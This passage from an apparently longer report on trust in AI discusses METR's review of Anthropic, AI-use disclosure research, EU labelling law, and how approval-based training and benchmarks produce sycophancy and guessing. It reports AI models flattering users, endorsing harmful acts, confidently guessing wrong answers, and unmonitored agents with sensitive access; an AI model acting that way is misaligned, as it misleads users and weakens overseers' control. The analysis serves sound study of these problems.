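Withheld evidence was a larger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and some of the public might share it. But the redactions prevent readers from examining METR's judgement on a subject where METR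 found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a rigorous verdict from a friendly one. Her argument applies to the public only indirectly, since few people would read the evidence, but the public would benefit if journalists and rival experts read it and objected to what they found.

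Gyges (2026) is more critical, and doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would generally have to stand aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

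METR's record is evidence on the other side, though not conclusive. It publicly called a central part of Anthropic's argument inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A reviewer unwilling to criticize Anthropic probably would not have written any of this. Both times, however, METR agreed with the August report's overall rating of "low", which is the part most likely to reach the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) included both parts of the October verdict in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology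 But Affirms Risk is Low", but a shorter headline would have had to leave one out.

The terms of access later changed. According to the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk team since October 2026, and Anthropic cannot veto their published analysis. But Anthropic can still redact the evidence, as the November assessment shows.

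### Certification labels

A certification label simplifies an assessment even more than a reviewer's summary does, reducing it to a pass. This makes the label easy to use but almost impossible to question. Its value depends on how often the certifier rejects bad systems.

Suppose five chatbots are right 95% of the time and five others 80% of the time. Someone who picks one at random and accepts its answers will be right 87.5% of the time. If a certifier passes all five of the better chatbots and one of the others, someone who picks at random from those six will be right 92.5% of the time. If it passes all ten, the label doesn't help people choose, but it may still make them trust the chatbots more, just as people trusted a model more after hearing that it was right half the time.

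Even a strict certifier's label can only help users choose a chatbot. Like a general warning, it is the same for every answer the chatbot gives. A label for a particular use, such as checking drug interactions, would be more informative, provided the certifier had tested the system with the people who would use it. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before anyone deploys such systems in healthcare, and their results suggest that a label based on exam scores could badly mislead patients.

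### Do candid developers lose trust to silent ones?

A developer that publishes its failures may look worse than one that publishes nothing. Economists have a standard argument for why this shouldn't last. In a simple example, three developers' tests find two, six and ten serious faults, and the public assumes that any silent developer has the average number of faults for the silent group. The developer with two faults gains by publishing, because the public would otherwise assume it had six. The average for the other two is then eight, so the developer with six gains by publishing too. Only the developer with ten stays silent, and the public can infer that its results are the worst.

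The argument works only if people know the tests exist and notice when a developer withholds the results. Many chatbot users have probably never heard of a system card, so they can't fault a developer for not publishing one. They may hear on the news about the faults one developer disclosed, but nothing about a competitor that published no results.

The companies' behaviour fits this less hopeful picture. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on the Transparency Index, and all five landed in the middle. The researchers suggest that big developers want to avoid a conspicuously low score but have little to gain from a high one. If the public rewarded openness, at least one of the five would have had good reason to try for a higher score.

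Evidence from individuals is more encouraging, but limited. In the experiment with fake reviews, people trusted a model more when they were told it was 50% accurate than when they were given no accuracy figure. In one of Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's experiments, readers found a text more credible after seeing a notice about AI's limitations. Participants in these studies weren't told anything alarming, and neither study compared an open company with a secretive one.

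Expert readers can react differently from the public. The August risk report disclosed, among other things, that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Mowshowitz's blog, reviews each of these disclosures, which somewhat improved its writer's view of the company. An expert knows that other developers may well have made similar mistakes without disclosing them, but someone who reads only that an AI company lost track of its agents can't make that comparison.

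According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the company's extensive reports and cards among the safety measures that hurt it commercially. He has an interest in presenting them as a sacrifice, and the harm could come from staff time and help to competitors as well as from lost trust. But if candour does drive customers away, developers will tend to disclose less voluntarily as competition grows. A law requiring every developer to publish the same kinds of results would remove much of that disadvantage, because a company could no longer look better by staying silent. The law would help users only if the required results covered the tasks people bring to chatbots and how well people do those tasks with a chatbot's help.

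## Does saying that AI was used lower trust?

Like developers, people who use AI may lose trust by being open about it. A professor who grades essays with AI, a newspaper that drafts articles with it and a haulage firm whose phone calls come from a bot all have to decide whether to tell people. Disclosure can affect trust in the person who used the AI, in the content, or in the machine that someone is talking to. It can lower one kind of trust without lowering another, since a student may think less of her professor and still believe that her grade is right.

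### Trust in the person

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed it than in those who didn't.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), the university's account of the work, reports that more than 5,000 people took part. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. These figures seem to describe average ratings, not the share of people who withdrew their trust.

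Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not participants already knew that AI was involved. The drop was smaller, but did not disappear, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust reliably fell further only when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector.

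Delegation alone can't explain the penalty. Glessmer (2025), who writes a blog on university teaching, notes that students trusted a professor less for grading with AI than for using a teaching assistant. She also quotes a finding that people trusted a person who disclosed AI use less than an AI doing the same task alone. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to confusion about roles, since others can't tell who did the work when a person and an AI share a job.

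### Why would honesty look bad?

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that a way of working is proper and accepted. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they break this explanation into steps. They propose that people first see AI use as different from how the job is normally done. This makes them question whether the person using it is committed to the job and whether the work is authentic, meaning that it reflects that person's own judgement. Those doubts, they argue, then lower trust.

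In one experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among those who saw the disclosure and 2.81 among those who didn't. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who hadn't seen the disclosure would trust the director more about 63% of the time.

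A dismissal letter is an unusually favourable case for the theory. Many people think a director should find his own words when dismissing someone, and they might have thought just as badly of him if a secretary had written the letter. The experiment also can't establish the order of the steps, as Schilke and Reimann concede. Disclosure lowered ratings of typicality, commitment and authenticity, but the researchers didn't vary these qualities one at a time, and participants who had come to dislike the director may have rated him lower on everything.

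Their other evidence is weaker. They asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT, then questioned the 76 who found this inappropriate. One question defined a kind of legitimacy as being "seen as common practice" and asked how the acquaintance might violate it, which prompted people to answer that using ChatGPT wasn't common practice. A more interesting result is that the other 54 had no objection, but the researchers used this only to screen participants.

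### Trust in the content

UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 participants in which labelling a news story "AI-generated" reduced trust in it by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

A label that lowers belief in true and false stories by the same amount does little to help readers. Suppose 80 of 100 stories are true, and readers believe 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. They judge 68 stories correctly, and 12.5% of the stories they believe are false. If a label lowers both rates by ten percentage points, that share falls only to about 11%, and readers judge just 62 stories correctly.

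The penalty may arise partly because readers misunderstand the label. Altay and Gilardi found that people took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had been involved, and that the penalty disappeared when a definition explained AI's limited role. Toff and Simon found that readers trusted labelled articles less, though they didn't think them less accurate or fair, and that listing the articles' sources reduced the effect. Both results suggest that newspapers should disclose more.

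*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on 40 people recruited around a research campus. Participants read short political and lifestyle articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. In the first session, nobody saw a disclosure. In the next two, one group saw a one-line disclosure, such as a note that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The other saw a paragraph on what the AI had done, with an assurance that human editors had reviewed the text and an address for reporting errors.

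After each article, readers could spend a token to see which news organisation and headline it was based on. After each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
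| Sessions that ended in a subscription | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The single-line disclosure did not lower trust. The detailed disclosure lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. This is odd because earlier studies had found readers more sensitive about politics. Even so, 22 of the 34 people in the final analysis preferred the detailed version. They thought it was more transparent, and several valued its promise of human review.

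The 28% appears to come from only 10 of 36 sessions, and the overall difference from no disclosure narrowly missed significance. The researchers also excluded six people who did not notice or read a disclosure, although everyone had been told to read it. On an ordinary news site, many more people would presumably miss it, which would reduce both its benefits and its drawbacks.

The increase in source-checking matters most for telling right answers from wrong ones, since a reader who looks at the source may catch a mistake. But readers cited curiosity about the topic more often than distrust as a reason for checking. The session without disclosure always came first, so some readers may also have checked less in that session to save tokens, which they wrongly believed were limited. Nobody tested whether readers who checked became better at judging the articles.

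### When a public institution is found out

For public institutions, the timing of a disclosure can matter more than its length. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on topics such as melanoma and hearing loss. Some participants saw posts labelled as generated or edited by AI, some saw a denial that AI was involved, and some saw neither. Another group saw unlabelled posts, then learned of news reports that the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it.

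As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts, but the labels still lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale where the average was 6.12. "Edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". Schilke and Reimann also found that softer wording didn't help. The result doesn't contradict Altay and Gilardi, who gave readers a full definition instead of a different verb.

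People who saw a label saying AI was used also learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues put the loss at 17%, which overstates it, because the figure comes from a logistic model and should mean that the odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower. On a quiz where people got about 79% right, that is a drop to roughly 76%, or a quarter of a question out of eight. A similar badge denying AI use didn't reduce learning, so the badge itself wasn't the distraction.

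People who learned afterwards that the CDC had used AI rated the agency's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had seen a label from the start. The effect of the early label itself is less clear. The results section gives a drop of 0.18 points in trustworthiness, but according to the discussion, early disclosure had no effect on the source's credibility.

The late group learned at the same time that the CDC had used AI and that it had chosen to hide this. Much of the extra loss of trust may therefore be a reaction to the concealment, which would be a fair reason to trust an institution less. An agency that simply hadn't thought to mention its software might lose less trust.

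### Trust in the machine

How people act when a machine identifies itself is a stricter test of trust than how they rate it on a scale. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to different versions of a call in which a voice bot offered them a load. In one version, the bot opened by introducing itself as the company's AI customer service. Other versions added the filler noises mentioned earlier, with or without this introduction.

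With disclosure, the share of drivers who responded fell by 11 percentage points, from roughly 85% to 74%, judging from the estimates in the experiment's online appendix. But disclosure made no detectable difference to call length or drivers' interest in taking the load. The platform may mainly have lost drivers who weren't going to accept anyway.

Filler words and interjections roughly halved the penalty for disclosure but didn't remove it. Among bots that used them, disclosing that the bot was AI still lowered the response rate by between five and six percentage points. They also raised the response rate for every version of the bot, and a bot that used them and disclosed did about as well as a plain bot that didn't disclose.

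The calls date from 2022 or earlier, when voice bots could do much less. In the sample recordings, when drivers ask what the load pays, the bot replies that somebody will discuss the price later. Drivers who had dealt with such bots before had good reason to hang up. Disclosure might drive away fewer drivers if the bot could negotiate.

### Where labels change little

Labeling a text as AI-written can lower trust in it without making it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and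 the labels did not significantly change this effect, even though almost everyone who saw a label believed it.

This result is compatible with the drops in trust found elsewhere, because people can weigh an argument without trusting whoever made it. But it suggests that labels may not protect the public from persuasion by AI. In the earlier experiment with a biased article, a disclaimer also didn't reduce the article's influence.

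Leib and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in behaviour. In their experiment, people followed advice to lie for money whether or not they knew that an AI had written it, probably because someone who wants an excuse to cheat doesn't care much where it comes from. But advice to be honest did not make people more honest.

These studies suggest that disclosing AI use affects people most when they are asked to judge a source, and least when the message gives them something they can assess or want to hear. Unfortunately, this means that a professor who openly uses AI for grading loses trust, while a propagandist who labels his arguments as AI-generated remains almost as persuasive.

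### Bias or a reasonable inference?

People can have good reason to mark down a health message labelled as AI-written, even when no AI had touched it. A reader who can't check a message has to go by what is usually true of messages like it, so if AI-written ones contain more errors, it is sensible to trust a labelled one less. The CDC experiment shows that the penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the text, which isn't enough to prove that readers were prejudiced or wrong to use the label.

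Many employees told the Melbourne and KPMG researchers that they had relied on AI output without checking it, so a client who hears that a designer or analyst used AI also has some reason to wonder how carefully that person checked the result. People who think AI is accurate lose less trust when they learn it was used, which supports the idea that the loss of trust partly reflects an estimate of the chance of a mistake.

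However, several findings don't fit this explanation well. If people were worried about unchecked errors, telling them that a human had reviewed the work should have helped more than it did, unless they didn't believe it. A person working with an AI should seldom be less reliable than the AI alone, yet people trusted the person less than the AI. And when people already knew that AI was involved, they learned nothing new about the quality of the work from the disclosure, but their trust still fell.

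So a good part of the penalty on people who say they used AI seems to come from disapproval rather than from expecting mistakes. An employee may reasonably resent even an accurate dismissal letter if it took the director ten seconds to produce, but that resentment isn't evidence that the facts in the letter are wrong.

The clearest error concerns people who don't say whether they used AI. Suppose 60 of 100 consultants write their reports with AI, but only 30 of them disclose it. Suppose also that 20% of AI-assisted reports contain a serious mistake, compared with 10% of other reports.

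| | Reports | With a serious mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use disclosed | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Nothing disclosed, AI used | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Nothing disclosed, no AI used | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Nothing disclosed, all | 70 | 10 | 14% |

A client who assumes that humans wrote all the undisclosed reports expects a mistake in 10% of them, when the true figure is 14%. He is right to trust the disclosed reports less, but he overestimates the difference and trusts the 30 consultants who kept quiet more than he should. Real readers seem to make a similar assumption. Long and colleagues found that people who saw no label generally didn't suspect AI, and that explicitly denying AI use didn't significantly increase credibility.

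The remedy in this example is more disclosure, because silence becomes a better sign of human work as more AI users disclose. Schilke and Reimann add that a duty to disclose must be enforced. Otherwise it penalises the people who obey it and rewards those who don't, so it may leave clients hardly better informed than before.

### Will the penalty fade?

Schilke and Reimann predict in the follow-up that if AI use lowers trust mainly because it seems unusual, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes routine. People who no longer find it surprising may not go on to ask whether the person was committed or sincere. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), their summary of the 13 experiments, they were more cautious and called it unclear whether the penalty would fade.

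Almost all of the 34 readers interviewed by Prajod and colleagues assumed that journalists already use AI and didn't mind them using it for editing. The shrinking aversion to AI in Zehnle and colleagues' review also suggests that the trust penalty for disclosing AI use will fade. But Reimann reports that even people who used AI often had less trust in those who disclosed using it, and Americans' general concern about AI has not fallen as use has grown. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) still found an "AI penalty", both for messages that AI had written and for those it had only helped with.

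None of these results settles whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will fade. Researchers would need to repeat the same experiment over several years, ideally with the same kinds of task. The penalty will probably fade fastest where people care only about the result, such as a delivery schedule or a spelling check. It may last much longer for condolence letters, references and dismissals, where the recipient also wants the writer to have made an effort.

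If the trust penalty fades, readers may have become used to the labels, as they may to warnings, without coming to accept AI. Some of Prajod and colleagues' participants already compared the detailed disclosures to cookie banners.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, some disclosures are no longer a choice. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) sets out the main ones:

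- Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI.
- Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content, so that software can detect it.
- Deployers must tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed or taken editorial control of.

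Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act Transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, a system need not identify itself if its nature is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The law also exempts certain systems that it authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. The Commission's guidelines count ordinary corrections of spelling and grammar as standard editing, which needs no mark.

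These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law passed in July 2026, delayed the marking requirement for some providers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer systems had to comply from the outset. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

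The law covers fewer situations than the experiments do. A freight company in the EU would have to make its voice bot identify itself unless it was obvious that it was a bot, and filler noises make that less obvious. But the professor, the graphic designer and the director who drafts a letter with ChatGPT would seem to have no duty to disclose under Article 50. The same would seem to be true of a newspaper whose editors had reviewed its AI-written articles, as in Prajod and colleagues' detailed disclosure.

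The exemption for reviewed text could make labels more useful to readers. If publishers labelled only what the law requires, a label on an article would mean that no human had checked it, which is a much better reason for doubt than the use of AI. If publishers also label reviewed articles, out of honesty or caution, readers can't tell whether a labelled article was checked unless the publisher mentions the review.

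Machine-readable marks may matter more to people who would rather not disclose that they used AI. Readers can't see the marks, but a colleague, client or journalist with the right software may be able to detect them. This makes staying silent riskier, because people lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves.

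## Does making chatbots pleasing and persuasive make them less candid?

Readers can learn from a label that AI wrote an answer, but by then the developer has already shaped the answer. A candid chatbot says when it doesn't know something and tells users when they are wrong, and users may not enjoy either. Developers want people to come back, so they have a reason to train chatbots to give answers people like. Whether this makes the answers worse depends on how often people like wrong ones.

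### How approval becomes training

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The company shows the model examples of ideal responses, then has the model write its own, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings combine several "reward signals", such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

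Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots on what people like. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Because people can't rate every response produced in training, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

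Training a chatbot on people's ratings doesn't reliably teach it to be accurate, because raters often can't check whether an answer is right. Length and fluency can sway them, as they sway other readers. Raters also tend to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing ratings in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

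Training can turn raters' slight preference into a chatbot's strong habit. Suppose two responses differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the gap between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Here the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the agreeable response scores about 0.41 higher.

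Training then raises the chatbot's average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version, this in theory multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by 1.5 to the power of 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used to give both responses equally often and β is 0.2, the new odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, so it now gives the agreeable response 88% of the time, although raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

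*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when training on approval makes a model more likely to agree with users. Roughly, this happens if responses that endorse the user score higher on average than the model's other likely responses. Such training can therefore also reduce sycophancy, if raters dislike false answers more than they like agreement. It has also corrected some errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

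### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues think chatbots make things up partly because of how developers test them. They compare a language model to an exam student who writes down something plausible when they don't know the answer. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever its guess has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

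Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some level of confidence *t*, the examiner should set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). If *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 points |
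|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), shows the effect on two of the company's own models, which answered obscure factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark.

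| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong answers | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | −201 | −56 |
| False trust if the user accepts every answer | 76% | 54% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the more careful model. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, even that model would have scored higher by answering nothing.

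Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the same benchmark to models from four companies. They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The paper reports scores with no penalty for errors and with one point deducted for each error, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

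| | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check | False trust without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 47%, 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 45%, 37% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy. Adopting it would make a developer's model more trustworthy but lower its score on any leaderboard that counts only right answers.

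The models also guessed less when the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question. Without the check, and with a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models could hold back some bad guesses but didn't by default. They were still overconfident, as all four scored below zero under a rule equivalent to a three-point penalty. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The questions were also unusually obscure, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often the models err in ordinary use.

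This is good evidence that benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks influence what developers release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its caution lowered its score. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first paper, and their explanation spreads the blame for made-up answers across the whole field. Changing the benchmarks also wouldn't change users' preferences, including their reluctance to use a system that hedges.

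### What agreement does to people

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is harder to measure than guessing, because people often ask for personal advice that has no agreed right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, therefore measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did.

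The figure seems to be the average of three results: 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. The first two are differences from the human rate, but the third is how often the models endorsed harmful or dishonest acts. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so a 48-point difference would put the models' rate at about 87%. But both rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, these were about 70% of the replies to these questions, including many that simply helped with the plan.

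The second set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so guessing at random would have produced 50%. Without comparison posts in which the poster was in the right, we can't tell whether the models were flattering people or judging poorly.

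The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. This set had no human comparison, but a rate that high is hard to justify.

The researchers then tested the effects of agreement on 2,405 Americans. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares the agreeable replies with the disapproving ones.

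| Effect of agreement | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

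In the imagined conflicts, the agreeable reply contradicted the community's verdict. If that verdict was right, people trusted the worse answer more. The result for people's own conflicts is less clear, because nobody established who was in the wrong. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may arise because the disapproving reply lowered trust. If an adviser calls someone's behaviour unacceptable regardless of what they did, that person has some reason to distrust the adviser.

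Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery, and described the agreeable AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Telling them that the reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their trust in it but not its influence on them, much as labelling political messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. A friendlier tone didn't change their judgement either.

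### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

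OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it sided with the users over the testers.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the reversal to users' complaints. In its first statement, which users reposted on its forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

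OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it's unclear how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. Still, the case shows how a developer can release a sycophantic model without intending to. The trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like agreement, so the results favoured the update.

The complaints also suggest that many people don't want a flatterer. Someone may enjoy one agreeable reply but tire of them after a week, or stop believing the praise when every idea gets it. However, people were complaining about an unusually obvious case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their study's preprint that they used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, from months before the update. That version already sided with the user in all four conflicts that participants imagined.

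### Training for warmth

A model can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

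The researchers tested the models before and after warmth training on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, including 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must describe the worse cases.

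The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Wrong suggestions also made the original models less accurate. Users can avoid this risk by asking the question without suggesting an answer.

Warmth itself seems to be responsible. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025, preprint) trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the error rate ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Simply instructing two models to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently.

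Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human writing, in which people who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. It also fits with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a friendly tone had no effect on people's judgement, because the friendly and neutral replies in that experiment made the same points, whereas training a model to sound friendly can change the points it makes.

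A company could train a model for warmth and accuracy together, which these researchers did not do, but it would have to look for the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge. A system card that reported only those scores would not show that the model had become more likely to agree with a sad user's mistake.

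### Persuasion and accuracy

Persuasion is in some ways the opposite of flattery, since a persuasive chatbot may have to contradict the user, but it creates a similar problem if what convinces people isn't true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. The models tried to persuade people of a given position on one of 707 issues, such as a tax or housing policy. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

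When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, the models shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation. The shift rose to 10.6 points when the instructions were to concentrate on facts and evidence, which worked better than any other strategy. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than the basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

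Facts seem to have persuaded people largely because there were many of them. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

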